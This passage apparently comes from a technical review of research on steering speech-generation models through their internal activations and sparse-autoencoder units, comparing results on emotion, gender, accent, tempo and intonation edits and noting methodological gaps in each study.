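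Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from Alibaba that accepts and produces both text and speech:

| Edit | Change in emotion match | WER | Predicted naturalness (UTMOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.0% | 4.00 |
| Random neurons doubled | +0.5 points | 22.5% | 3.99 |
| Selected neurons doubled | +4.3 points | 29.7% | 3.99 |
| Selected neurons tripled | +8.9 points | 203.7% | 3.91 |

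The emotion match, the share of clips that emotion2vec classified as the requested emotion, was 25.1% before any edit. Doubling the selected neurons raised it only slightly, but the change was audible. In a test, 20 listeners chose the edited clip as the better match for the requested emotion in 62% of comparisons and the unedited clip in 27%, and were undecided in the rest.

Zhao and colleagues calculated WER from the text the model writes alongside its speech, so a WER above 200% means the model was producing very different text, not just pronouncing words unclearly. The naturalness score hardly changed.

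The damage was smaller when people, instead of an automatic classifier, judged which attempts had succeeded. Doubling the activations of the neurons selected this way raised the emotion match by 3.2 points and WER to only 24.6%. Both methods selected the same number of neurons, so the damage depends partly on how researchers choose them.

The effect also varied between models and speakers. The same method barely changed the emotion match in MiniCPM-o 4.5. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the effects for anger and surprise extended to speakers whom Zhao and colleagues had not used to find the neurons, but the effect for happiness mostly did not. The IndexTTS2 study does not report whether its test voices were also used to select units, so its results may not hold as well for new voices.

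### Laughter, perceived gender and tempo in CosyVoice 3

Koriagin and colleagues trained their dictionary on real recordings instead of generated speech. They edited one unit at a time at layer 20 of CosyVoice 3's backbone and generated 10 texts in 40 voices. The strengths in the table use their own scale:

| Property | Measure | Strength −50 | No edit | Positive strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Average probability from a detector | Not reported | 0.015 | 0.791 (at 60) |
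| Perceived gender | Average probability of a male voice | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 (at 50) |
| Tempo | Voiced duration | 10.57 s | 3.96 s | 2.75 s (at 50) |

These changes are large, and they came from single units, whereas the IndexTTS2 study used six for each emotion. But Koriagin and colleagues applied the edit to the speech tokens of the reference recording as well as to the newly generated speech, so the backbone was copying from an altered representation of the voice. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain if they edited only the generated speech.

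The 79% laughter result is an average probability, not the share of clips that contained a laugh. The edit was active throughout each clip, so a user who wants one laugh after a joke would have to switch it on at the right moment. CosyVoice 3 already lets users mark the position in the text with a "[laughter]" tag. Laughter could also replace some of the words, and the detector would not show this.

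Koriagin and colleagues also do not say whether the same laughter detector scored both the trial edits and the final test. If it did, its mistakes could have affected both the choice of unit and the result.

The gender unit worked on both male and female reference voices, so the change in the average did not come from one group alone. The edit could affect the sound only by changing which speech tokens the backbone chose, which suggests that those tokens carry much information about gender. But a classifier judged the results, and listeners might hear an unnatural voice instead of a convincing male or female one. It would also help to know whether the 40 edited voices still sounded different from each other. If they all moved towards the same voice, the edit would be replacing speakers instead of changing one property of each.

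The slow tempo setting made the voiced speech 2.7 times as long, while the fast setting shortened it by 31%. If "voiced" excludes silence, the increase cannot come from longer pauses alone. It could come from stretched vowels, but also from repeated words or meaningless sounds, and these cannot be distinguished by duration alone.

Koriagin and colleagues write that the tempo edit preserved the spoken content, but they give no WER to support this. A test on the related CosyVoice 2 suggests that slowing speech can damage its content. When Verdini and colleagues slowed that model's speech by adding an averaged direction, the rate fell from 3.44 to 2.13 words per second and WER rose from 7.3% to 55.3%. Koriagin and colleagues edited a different model in a different way, so their WER may be much lower, but they also slowed the speech even more.

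### What is missing from the CosyVoice 3 study

The paper and its appendices report no WER, speaker similarity, naturalness score or listener rating for any of the three edits, and no results for random units or an averaged direction. The experiments therefore show that the edits can strongly change the measured properties, but they don't show that this requires SAE units or that the rest of the speech stays the same.

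The error bars show the standard error across the 40 voices and 10 texts, which indicates how precisely Koriagin and colleagues measured each average. They do not fill these gaps, because a precisely measured increase in laughter could still come with missing words.

The baseline is also unclear, because Koriagin and colleagues do not say whether the speech labelled unedited passed through the SAE. If it didn't, reconstruction error could account for part of the measured changes.

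Their three examples also give little evidence of how often steering works. They mention using emotion and accent classifiers to score trial edits, but report no steering results for either property. The broader tests in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* showed mostly small effects on emotion and accent scores.

Many of the missing checks would be easy to run. A speech recogniser could transcribe the existing clips, and a speaker-recognition model could compare the voices. When they released the paper in June 2026, Koriagin and colleagues said they planned to publish the SAE weights and code, which would let others test random units and averaged directions under the same conditions.

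### Misuse

The IndexTTS2 study warns that people could use emotional control to produce manipulative or misleading speech, including impersonations, and that methods for finding controllable features inside a model could also be misused. The researchers call for work on consent, preventing misuse and detecting emotional synthetic speech, but do not test any safeguards. Koriagin and colleagues do not discuss misuse.

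## Editing audio codecs and speaker embeddings

An edit to an audio codec's features goes directly to the decoder, with no language model choosing tokens in between, so even a slight edit can change the sound. The words come from an existing recording, and an error cannot affect later token choices.

The drawback is that no step replaces implausible vectors with plausible ones before decoding. The decoder also produces as many time steps as it receives, so an edit cannot slow the overall pace of a recording. This limits how far an edit can change accent or apparent age, which depend partly on timing.

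### Gender, age and accent in five codecs

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California published tests on EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer, Mimi and the tokenizer of the speech generator Qwen3-TTS. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), that tokenizer follows Mimi's design, with one codebook for content and 15 for acoustic detail.

The researchers trained a TopK dictionary for each codec on the vectors that leave its quantiser. EnCodec's vectors have 128 numbers, so its dictionary has 1,280 units, with 13 active per time step. The dictionaries for DAC and SpeechTokenizer each have 10,240 units, with 103 active. The recordings came from *Vox-Profile* (2025), a benchmark for speaker traits such as age, sex and accent.

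For each pair of groups, such as women and men, the researchers chose 30 units per group by how often each unit was active. They then overwrote whichever of these units were active, setting the target group's units to positive values and the original group's units to negative values, at strengths from 0 to 20. One classifier estimated age and gender, and another estimated accent. The baseline was speech passed through the SAE without edits.

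| Edit | Change in the classifier's estimate |
|---|---|
| Female to male | Strong in all five codecs |
| Male to female | Strong in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen tokenizer, weaker in DAC and EnCodec |
| Over 60 to 18–30 | Predicted age fell in all five |
| 18–30 to over 60 | Rose most in SpeechTokenizer, to 52 years, and stayed below the baseline in EnCodec |
| American to British | Moved towards British in all five, irregularly in DAC and EnCodec |
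| British to American | Large at strength 0 in EnCodec, DAC and the Qwen tokenizer, and grew with strength in Mimi |
| American to South Asian | Modest at strength 0, often with little or no gain from more strength |
| South Asian to American | Generally grew or levelled off as strength increased |

Edits changed gender more reliably than any other attribute. The three codecs that responded strongly to male-to-female edits all have a first codebook trained to imitate a self-supervised speech model, unlike DAC and EnCodec. That training may make gender easier to edit, but the codecs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

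Making young speakers sound old was much harder than the reverse. Even the best result, 52 years, was well short of the classifier's average estimate of 63 for real speakers over 60. EnCodec was also a poor starting point for measuring age, because compressing and rebuilding the young speakers' recordings raised their average predicted age from 27.8 to 36.7 even without an SAE.

The South Asian results are the hardest to interpret. The accent classifier has only three categories (North American, British and other), and Wang and colleagues treated "other" as South Asian. A voice that moved towards a French or Nigerian accent could therefore have counted as a success. Even on the original recordings, the classifier gave American speakers an average American probability of only 57.3% when the alternative was "other", compared with 89.6% when the alternative was British.

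### Why strength zero is already an edit

Many of the shifts appeared at a strength of zero, because overwriting with zero switches off the active selected units of both groups. At that strength, the female-to-male and male-to-female edits are therefore the same operation applied to different recordings.

This may explain some of the asymmetries. Switching off the gender units was enough to sharply reduce the female probability of women's recordings in all five codecs. Switching off the age units lowered the predicted age of older speakers in four codecs, but it also lowered that of young speakers in EnCodec and the Qwen tokenizer. The classifiers may tend towards "male", "young" or "American" when the usual cues are missing. If so, edits towards those labels can succeed by removing cues, while edits away from them have to add convincing ones.

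Overwriting also makes low strengths difficult to interpret. If a unit's strength is normally 5, setting it to 1 turns it down, even when the aim is to add the trait. This could be why the Qwen tokenizer's young speakers sounded younger at low strengths and older only as the strength increased. At high strengths, the edit may push the vectors so far from normal speech that the classifier responds erratically.

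### Damage to words and sound quality

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the gender edits and the edits between American and British accents generally raised WER and lowered predicted sound quality, compared with speech that had passed through the SAE unedited. Larger shifts often, but not always, came with more damage. At strength zero, the female-to-male edit shifted speech from Mimi and the Qwen tokenizer by similar amounts, but Mimi preserved the words and sound quality better.

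They conclude that the selected units do not fully isolate speaker traits from other information. This seems right, and overwriting the units probably adds to the damage. A unit's strength normally varies from one time step to the next, but overwriting replaces all its active values with a single number. If the unit also helps distinguish vowels, that distinction is lost.

Other work on codecs also suggests that it will be difficult to edit one property of speech without changing others. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, found that the codes mix information about words, speaker identity and pitch, even in codecs designed to separate them. In SpeechTokenizer, for example, the first codebook carries most of the information about the words and little about the speaker, but the later codebooks also carry some information about the words. Wang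 and colleagues edited the combined output of all the codebooks, so their units could reflect any of this information.

Editing only certain codebooks might do less harm. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, rebuilt speech from only the first few codebooks of 17 codecs and compared classifiers' decisions with those for the original recordings. On average, matching the original decisions took the smallest share of the codebooks for sex, one of the largest for age group, and a share in between for accent. This fits with gender being the easiest trait to steer, but no one has tested whether editing only the early codebooks would preserve the rest of the speech.

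Wang and colleagues ran a control on Mimi only, editing random units, and gender predictions stayed close to the baseline. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance of the codec would have produced the gender result, although the random edit probably changed fewer time steps than the gender edit.

No listeners judged the edited speech. Lee and colleagues warn that a classifier may assign the same label to two voices that people hear differently, for example when the pitch is preserved but the timbre changes. The damage to the speech may also have affected the classifiers' outputs.

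### Choosing units on the test recordings

Vox-Profile uses different speakers for training, validation and testing, but Wang and colleagues chose the units using the test recordings and their trait labels. They argue that this is not data leakage because the method assumes the recordings and labels are available, and the selection can be updated when new ones arrive.

That defence is reasonable if the aim is only to find where a trait is represented in a particular set of recordings, but weaker if the aim is to find units for "female" or "British" in general. The selected units may fit the voices, microphones or sentences in that set, an advantage the random units did not have. The accent classifier comes from the same benchmark, so it could have learned some of the same coincidences.

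The risk is probably greater for accent than for gender, because accent may vary with the source dataset. The existing splits make it easy to settle this by choosing the units on the training speakers and editing only the test speakers.

### An earlier study of accent

In the group's first study, from March 2026, Wang and colleagues averaged each recording's codec vectors over time, trained SAEs on the averages, and tested how well a classifier could identify accents from the SAE units. They did not change any audio. They used EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, with 16 combinations of dictionary size and number of active units.

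They measured interpretability by the change in F1 score when the classifier used the units instead of the original averages. DAC did best in 13 of the 16 settings for telling American from British accents. SpeechTokenizer did best in 14 for telling American accents from those outside both North America and the British Isles. A small drop in F1 shows that the SAE kept the accent information, but not that a person could understand the units.

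EnCodec performed worst, partly because of how the comparison worked. The number of active units depended on vector length, so in the sparsest setting EnCodec had seven and DAC had 52. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. The comparison between versions of EnCodec is fairer because their vectors all have the same length. With the smallest dictionary in the sparsest setting, the F1 score fell by 7.3 points at 1.5 kilobits a second and 17.3 points at 6 kilobits. The later editing study used only the 6-kilobit version, so another existing version may be easier to edit.

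The most useful finding for steering concerns how the units carry accent. Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on which units were active and another on the sorted strengths, without the units' identities. The table gives the fall in F1 score, in points, for American against British accents with the same settings:

| Codec | All information | Only which units are active | Only the strengths |
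|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits | 17.3 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| DAC | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| Mimi | 6.4 | 8.1 | 38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4.5 | 7.2 | 23.8 |

Accent depended more on how strongly units were active in EnCodec and DAC, and more on which units were active in Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. Either pattern could limit the later edits. Choosing units by how often they are active could miss accent differences that lie mainly in the strengths, which may be one reason DAC and EnCodec responded irregularly. An edit that never switches on an inactive unit cannot reproduce the full set of units that Mimi uses for another accent. These explanations are tentative because the first study averaged over whole recordings, while the second edited individual time steps.

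### Whether EnCodec suits sparse units at all

Aparin and colleagues dropped EnCodec from the AudioSAE study because its learned code was not sparse enough, but other researchers have trained SAEs on it. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* reports EnCodec dictionaries in which 55% to 95% of the units are inactive at any one time.

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because 5% of a 16,384-unit dictionary is still about 800 active units, more than six times as many numbers as the original vector has. A TopK dictionary limits how many units are active, but 13 units won't describe the sound well if the codec needs more.

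A code that is far from sparse can still be useful for editing. The researchers trained probes to predict pitch, loudness and brightness from the units. To make an edit, they added a probe's weights for a chosen value, such as the note C5, to the unit strengths. In an EnCodec example from a chorale, each edit mainly changed the intended property. However, they illustrate the edits with a single recording and report no error rate or listening test. They also trained on about 31 hours of music, and pitch and loudness are much simpler than accent.

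Another option is to design a codec for editing. In most codecs, each code describes a short stretch of time, so information about the speaker is spread across the whole sequence. *Exploring Token-Space Manipulation in Latent Audio Tokenizers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2026) presents LATTE, a codec whose codes occupy learned slots that can each use information from a whole segment of speech.

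They ranked the slots by how much their contents differed between speakers, then copied the top five from one person's recording into another's. Similarity to the target speaker was 90.0 out of 100, compared with 67.8 when they copied five random slots. The random slots are a better-matched control than the one for Mimi, because both edits replaced the same number of slots. But the two people said the same sentence, so copying some of the words along with the voice would have done little harm. The slots for speaker identity also overlapped with those for gender and accent.

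### Units in speaker embeddings

An edit to a speaker embedding applies to the whole recording. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) trained SAEs on about 1.1 million embeddings from customer-support calls. The embeddings came from TitaNet, a speaker-recognition model that represents each clip with 192 numbers.

In a dictionary of 200 units, one unit identified Spanish speech with 99.2% precision and 95.5% recall, and another identified hold music with 92.3% precision and 99.1% recall. Most of the English clips that wrongly activated the Spanish unit seemed to come from native Spanish speakers, so the unit may respond partly to accent. No unit represented English, which made up most of the training data. Pluth and colleagues suggest that English is the SAE's default and that the Spanish unit marks a departure from it.

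In a dictionary of 300 units, the Spanish unit split into one for male speakers and one for female speakers. An editor who changed only one could miss many speakers.

To test steering, Pluth and colleagues set the Spanish unit to −1 in Spanish clips and to +1 in English clips. They scored each embedding by its similarity to the average Spanish embedding minus its similarity to the average English one. The mean score fell from 0.160 to −0.520 for the Spanish clips and rose from −0.091 to 0.475 for the English clips. Changing the music unit had a similar effect on clips of music and speech.

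The edited Spanish clips scored much further toward English than real English clips did, so the edit probably overshot. A large shift is also unsurprising, because when a unit separates two groups this well, its direction is likely part of the difference between their averages, and moving along it will change the score almost automatically. Pluth and colleagues did not test random units for comparison.

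The experiment shows that changing one unit can move an embedding from one group towards another. TitaNet has no decoder, so the experiment produced no sound and doesn't show whether a generator given the edited embedding would produce speech with a Spanish accent. The generator would be even less likely to produce speech in Spanish, since the words normally come from the input text.

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LISE* that SAEs are a poor fit for speaker embeddings. They write that language contains thousands of distinct concepts, but people describe voices with only a few dozen terms, and most vocal qualities vary continuously. This is a good reason to prefer a small dictionary but a weaker objection to SAEs themselves, because their units also vary continuously in strength.

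Wu and colleagues' alternative rebuilds each embedding from 35 components whose weights cannot be negative. For each component, 25 listeners heard voices with very high and very low weights, then decided which group other voices belonged to. They were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that allows negative weights. All the voices came from the extremes of each component, which made the task easier. Wu and colleagues did not test an SAE.

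These listeners judged real recordings, so the result supports the claim that the components describe voices but does not test whether they can control generated speech. In what they call a preliminary exploration, Wu and colleagues also fed the component vectors to the speech generator SpeechT5 and published the resulting audio. They have not yet tested systematically whether increasing a component changes a generated voice in the way listeners would expect.

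## Which layer to edit, and how edits accumulate over time

If an edit pushes a speech generator's backbone towards faster speech at every token, the effect can build up over a sentence, because each push after the first acts on a model that is already continuing fast speech.

An edit affects later tokens both through the tokens the backbone picks and through the attention cache, where a transformer stores results from earlier steps to avoid recomputing them. Layers above the edit store results based on the edited activation, and the model uses those results to compute later tokens. Voice copying may make the build-up worse, because the backbone treats all the speech it has generated so far, including the edited speech, as part of the voice it should continue.

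### A direction for tempo

In September 2026, Verdini and colleagues published the most detailed study of this problem, using speaking rate as the test case. To compute their averaged direction, they made slow and fast copies of 500 recordings of 39 speakers from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings, with the pitch-preserving algorithm WSOLA. The fast copies ran at 1.4 to 2 times the original speed and the slow ones at 0.55 to 0.8 times.

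They then ran the originals and both sets of copies through Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and CosyVoice 2, making each model follow the recording's own tokens. They computed the direction at one layer of each model.

Two other ways of finding the direction worked less well. Sorting natural recordings by speaking rate produced slow and fast groups that contained different sentences, and the gap between the groups along the resulting direction was about six times smaller. Changing the tempo by a given amount then took three to six times the strength. Recordings of a model instructed to speak fast or slowly gave a direction that often mixed tempo with pitch and emotion.

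The direction from time-stretched speech could contain traces of the WSOLA processing. These traces are probably not the main cause of the tempo change, because the direction from natural recordings also changed tempo, though more weakly. A bigger limitation is that few properties have a tool like WSOLA. For example, no simple algorithm makes a neutral recording angry without changing anything else.

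### Adding and clamping

As before, v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and p is the position of an activation x along it, measured from c, the average activation on speech at its original speed:

p = (x − c) · v̂

Verdini and colleagues measure strength in units of Δ, half the distance between the average positions of fast and slow speech. At strength k, the additive edit is

x′ = x + kΔv̂

Because v̂ · v̂ = 1, the new position is p′ = p + kΔ. The edit moves the activation by the same amount whatever its starting position, even if that position is already past the intended tempo.

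Clamping treats kΔ as a target instead:

x′ = x + (kΔ − p)v̂

The new position is p′ = p + (kΔ − p) = kΔ, whatever p was, so clamping twice has the same effect as clamping once. The correction, kΔ − p, is zero at the target and changes sign if the activation overshoots, which pushes it back.

As a made-up example, suppose the target is 2, the first token starts at 0, and each later token starts at 75% of the previous token's final position.

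| Token | Starting position | After adding 2 | After clamping to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 (push of 2) |
| Second | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 (push of 0.5) |

If the pattern continued, the additive edit would level off at a position of 8, four times the target. If each token started exactly where the last one finished, the position would never level off. If the backbone sped up by itself and started the second token at 3, adding would raise the position to 5, while clamping would lower it to the target of 2.

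Clamping can correct drift that comes back through earlier tokens, but it cannot detect a build-up in the higher layers' cache. It measures the position along the direction at the edited layer, and the layers up to that point use earlier tokens but not the altered results that higher layers have stored. Clamping also removes natural variation along that direction, such as slowing down at the end of a phrase, which could make the rhythm too even.

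### Evidence that edits build up

Verdini and colleagues tracked Qwen3-TTS word by word through one very long sentence, in 10 voices. With the additive edit at k = 2, the speech kept accelerating to the end, whereas clamping at the same k raised the rate within a few words and then held it steady. At k = −2, the additive edit failed within the first few words and the model never finished the sentence, but with clamping it spoke slowly to the end.

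This is the clearest evidence of accumulation in a speech generator, but it comes from one sentence and one model. Some weaker evidence comes from *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, where the researchers faded their edits to zero over each sentence because constant edits could make the pitch of Qwen3-TTS keep rising.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) pushed the speech model Moshi towards sadness at every time step. A classifier's average sadness score was 0.36 for the first 1.2 seconds of the clips and 0.65 for whole clips. That fits with the effect of the edits building up over time, but the classifier may simply be more confident when it hears more speech.

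### Very slow speech

The main comparison used k = −2 and a single 17-word sentence, spoken in 50 voices by Qwen3-TTS and 20 by each of the other models:

| Model | Edit | Words per second | WER | Predicted naturalness | Speaker similarity | Never ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | 3.39 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Additive | 0.56 | 86.1% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 92% |
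| Qwen3-TTS | Clamped | 2.14 | 8.6% | 2.76 | 0.52 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | 3.12 | 0.84 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | Additive | 0.67 | 40.6% | 2.13 | 0.53 | 25% |
| MOSS-TTS | Clamped | 2.05 | 9.1% | 2.93 | 0.79 | 0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | 3.52 | 0.81 | 0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | Additive | 2.13 | 55.3% | 2.98 | 0.73 | 0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | Clamped | 2.46 | 16.2% | 3.26 | 0.81 | 0% |

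"Never ended" means the model was still generating when it reached the token limit. With the additive edit, Qwen3-TTS lost the speaker's voice and almost never stopped generating, while CosyVoice 2 always stopped but garbled the words.

Clamping was much better in all three models, but in Qwen3-TTS it reduced speaker similarity from 0.71 to 0.52 and predicted naturalness from 3.39 to 2.76.

The comparison also gives clamping an advantage, because the same k changes tempo more with the additive edit. Slowing MOSS-TTS by roughly a quarter took a k of about −0.7 with the additive edit and about −1.5 with clamping. A k of −2 is therefore about three times what the additive edit needs for that slowdown, but only about a third more than clamping needs. Comparing the two at the same speaking rate would be fairer.

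In Qwen3-TTS, though, clamping seems to have a wider usable range. Verdini and colleagues looked for an additive strength that would slow the model by 25%, but the most they achieved was 15%.

### Moderate changes

Most users would want smaller changes. Verdini and colleagues therefore set targets of 0.75 and 1.25 times the unedited speed, searched for the k that came closest under each rule, and tested it on 20 new sentences in five voices. For comparison, they applied WSOLA to the unedited speech. Each cell for the two edits gives the speed reached, then the WER:

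| Model and target | Additive | Clamped | WSOLA (WER only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, slower | 0.85 / 0.6% | 0.74 / 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-TTS, faster | 1.30 / 0.7% | 1.25 / 0.7% | 0.7% |
| MOSS-TTS, slower | 0.79 / 5.0% | 0.72 / 8.5% | 10.4% |
| MOSS-TTS, faster | 1.32 / 11.2% | 1.24 / 5.9% | 10.4% |
| CosyVoice 2, slower | 0.72 / 1.1% | 0.73 / 1.7% | 1.1% |
| CosyVoice 2, faster | 1.16 / 4.1% | 1.23 / 17.6% | 0.7% |

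Both the additive edit and clamping kept the words intact in Qwen3-TTS. In MOSS-TTS, the additive edit had the lower WER for slow speech, and clamping had the lower WER for fast speech. In each case, the rule with the lower WER had also changed the tempo less, so the difference may reflect the smaller tempo change more than the rule itself.

Clamping did worst when speeding up CosyVoice 2's speech. The additive edit kept more of the words but fell short of the target speed. Verdini and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule a model tolerates is usually enough for moderate changes, and that clamping is safer for long sentences or strong edits. That seems reasonable, but the CosyVoice 2 result means clamping still needs testing in each model and direction.

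The same strengths also worked on new material. On Seed-TTS-Eval, a public test with 1,088 English sentences and 666 reference voices, they produced speeds of 0.68 to 0.77 times normal for the slow target and 1.21 to 1.33 times normal for the fast one. CosyVoice 2 again had a WER of 17.6% when clamped to speak faster, compared with 2.4% unedited.

Speaker similarity fell most in Qwen3-TTS, from 0.581 to 0.471 for clamped fast speech. Verdini and colleagues point out that 99.9% of pairs of different speakers in the test score below 0.466. But 0.471 is an average, so many clips probably scored below 0.466 too. The voice usually stays much closer to the right speaker than to a random one, but the loss of similarity could still be audible.

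### What listeners preferred

In a listening test, 36 people made 800 comparisons between clamped speech from Qwen3-TTS and unedited speech that WSOLA had stretched to the same tempo. They preferred the clamped version 48.2% of the time and the stretched version 40.8%, and heard no difference in the rest. The overall preference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the results for slow and fast speech were not significant separately.

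Clamping is therefore at least competitive with an ordinary audio tool on naturalness. It can also set the right tempo as the model generates speech, without a second pass over the finished audio. The test didn't include additive edits, so it doesn't show which steering rule sounds better.

### Where tempo can be changed

Verdini and colleagues chose which layer to edit by comparing several. At each layer they tested, they clamped the speech to k = 2 and k = −2 in 10 voices and measured the difference in words per second. They also trained a probe at each of these layers to tell slow speech from fast.

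The probes were almost perfect at nearly every layer, so their accuracy didn't help in choosing which layer to edit. The edits did almost nothing in the early layers, worked best near the middle, and weakened again towards the output. The best layer was 14 of 28 in Qwen3-TTS, 18 of 36 in MOSS-TTS and 14 of 24 in CosyVoice 2.

Late edits may be weaker because fewer layers remain to carry them forward. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) offers this explanation for a similar result in a diffusion language model. Editing sentiment at layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 points at layers 9 to 11, even though probes were most accurate in the later layers. The number of remaining layers does not explain why early edits failed to change tempo in the speech models.

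The middle is not always the best place. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, tried to turn one speaker into another in VoxCPM2, a generator that produces continuous values instead of discrete speech tokens. They edited the positions of the reference recording in an eight-layer part of the model, before any speech had been generated. In a test of 60 speaker pairs, the table shows how often the output moved towards the target speaker and ended up closer to the target than to the original:

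| Layer | Probe accuracy | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 94.7% | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | 96.3% | 52 of 60 |
| 7 (last) | 97.0% | 0 of 60 |

The failure occurs because the next part of the model reads only the final position in the sequence. Information from the reference recording has to reach that position through attention, and no attention step remains after the last layer. A probe can still accurately read the speaker's identity from positions that can no longer affect the sound.

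Listeners confirmed the pattern. Given a new recording of the target speaker, they judged the first-layer edit a better match than the last-layer edit 76% of the time, and a better match than a change of the same size in an unrelated direction 72% of the time.

Editing a late layer can work if the next component reads the edited activation directly. In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) changed falling intonation to rising, and the reverse, by editing the final layer of the backbones of CSM and Fish Audio S2. In both systems, a smaller network uses that layer's output to generate most of the codes for each moment of sound. The best layer to edit therefore depends on the model's design and the positions edited, as well as on the property being changed.

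### What to test before clamping sparse units

Verdini and colleagues used one averaged direction per model, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiments with SAE units, for which the best layer could be different. Koriagin and colleagues found their CosyVoice 3 tempo unit at layer 20 of 24, well past the layer that worked best for tempo in CosyVoice 2. A proper comparison of layers would need an SAE at every candidate layer and edits matched for size.

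It is also unknown whether the tempo unit's effect builds up over the course of an utterance. Koriagin and colleagues added to the unit at every speech token and reported the total duration of voiced speech, which does not distinguish steadily slow speech from speech that keeps slowing down. Measuring the speaking rate word by word in long sentences would settle this.

Clamping a unit fixes how much that unit contributes, but other active units with overlapping directions can still move the activation along the clamped unit's direction. Many units are also off most of the time, so holding one at a fixed strength for a whole sentence could put the model in a state it never reaches in normal speech. Researchers would first need to measure how the unit's strength varies in slow, normal and fast speech, then test whether setting it to a typical value works better than adding to it.

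The SAE's reconstruction error could accumulate as well. An edit that replaces the activation with the SAE's decoded version at every token, as Koriagin and colleagues' does, adds a small error to the feedback loop each time. Generating long sentences with the SAE inserted but no unit changed would show how much drift this causes.

### Editing only when it is needed

Another way to limit accumulation is to stop editing. Chang, Chang and colleagues did this in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), which studies models that listen and speak at the same time. These full-duplex models often miss the start of a user's interruption.

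Chang and colleagues converted activations in the middle layers into predictions of the next token. These layers tended to predict the user's next words while the user was talking and the model's own next words while the model was talking. After an interruption, one of the models, PersonaPlex, took seven or eight time steps (about 0.6 seconds) to switch back to predicting the user's words. They call this delay state inertia.

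Their edit uses a direction computed as the mean activation while listening minus the mean activation while speaking. When a detector detects the rise in sound energy as the user starts to speak, the edit adds this direction at full strength for one time step, two-thirds strength for the next and one-third for a third, then stops after about a quarter of a second in total.

They tested it with 100 short questions in which the first word matters most, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the share of answers that mentioned the first word or a synonym:

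| Model | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 49% / 74% | 28% / 40% | 45% / 72% |
| Moshi | 43% / 67% | 22% / 29% | 34% / 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 10% / 29% | 3% / 16% | 17% / 24% |

The edit recovered most of the lost first words in PersonaPlex and Moshi. The results for Raon-SpeechChat are harder to interpret because that model rarely answered correctly even without an interruption.

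The PersonaPlex figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chang and colleagues chose the edit's layer, strength and length by scores on the same benchmark and reported the best result. Moshi improved with the same settings, so the gain is less likely to be just a product of tuning. Chang and colleagues did not report a test with a random direction of the same size.

In PersonaPlex, edits lasting three time steps worked best, and longer edits gradually did worse. Accumulation could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a longer edit may interfere with replying because it is still pushing the model to listen. Triggering the edit at the wrong moments also lowered answer quality, so the method depends on a good detector. The edit made no clear difference on a broader test of interruptions, perhaps because many of those questions start with phrases like "hold on", which give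 the model time to switch to listening.

Vigneaux and Cole also applied their edit only from the start of a sentence's last word, for as long as that word had lasted in the unedited version. Depending on the model and direction, 56% to 72% of recordings switched between falling and rising intonation, and predicted naturalness stayed within 0.2 points of unedited speech with the intended intonation. They did not run a listening test.

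Their results also suggest that feedback can help. Editing finished recordings, with the timing fixed and only the finer codes regenerated, degraded the voice more than editing during generation. Vigneaux and Cole think this is because a model that is still generating can fit the timing and later tokens to the new intonation.

Research on text models also suggests that frequent edits are riskier. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied a constant additive edit over 20 turns of conversation. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended topic fell from 36% to 10% because the model began to repeat itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids repeated edits by changing the attention cache once, after the model has read the prompt.

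*VERS* (2026) edited a text model only at paragraph breaks, about 3% to 5% of its tokens, and found that the effects did not build up over long answers. It also replayed the same answers with and without the edits. Because the tokens were identical, the edits could influence the probabilities of most later tokens only through the cache, and they changed those probabilities very little. If speech generators behave the same way, most of the drift comes through the tokens they choose, and clamping can correct that part.

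## Whether units that predict a property also control it

If a unit's strength rises and falls with the pitch of a voice, turning the unit up won't necessarily raise the pitch, because the effect of an edit depends on how the later layers respond to the direction that the unit writes. Many of the scores for selecting units nevertheless rely on the assumption that a unit that predicts a property also controls it.

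A simplified model makes the difference clear. Suppose the later layers set the pitch to g · x, where x is the activation and g is a fixed list of weights. Adding α times a unit's direction d changes the pitch by

g · (x + αd) − g · x = α(g · d)

A unit whose strength varies with pitch from one recording to the next predicts pitch well, even if g · d is zero. Suppose two numbers in the activation each hold a copy of the pitch, but the later layers use only the second, so g = (0, 1). A unit that responds to the first number and writes to it has d = (1, 0). This unit predicts pitch perfectly, but editing it has no effect because g · d = 0.

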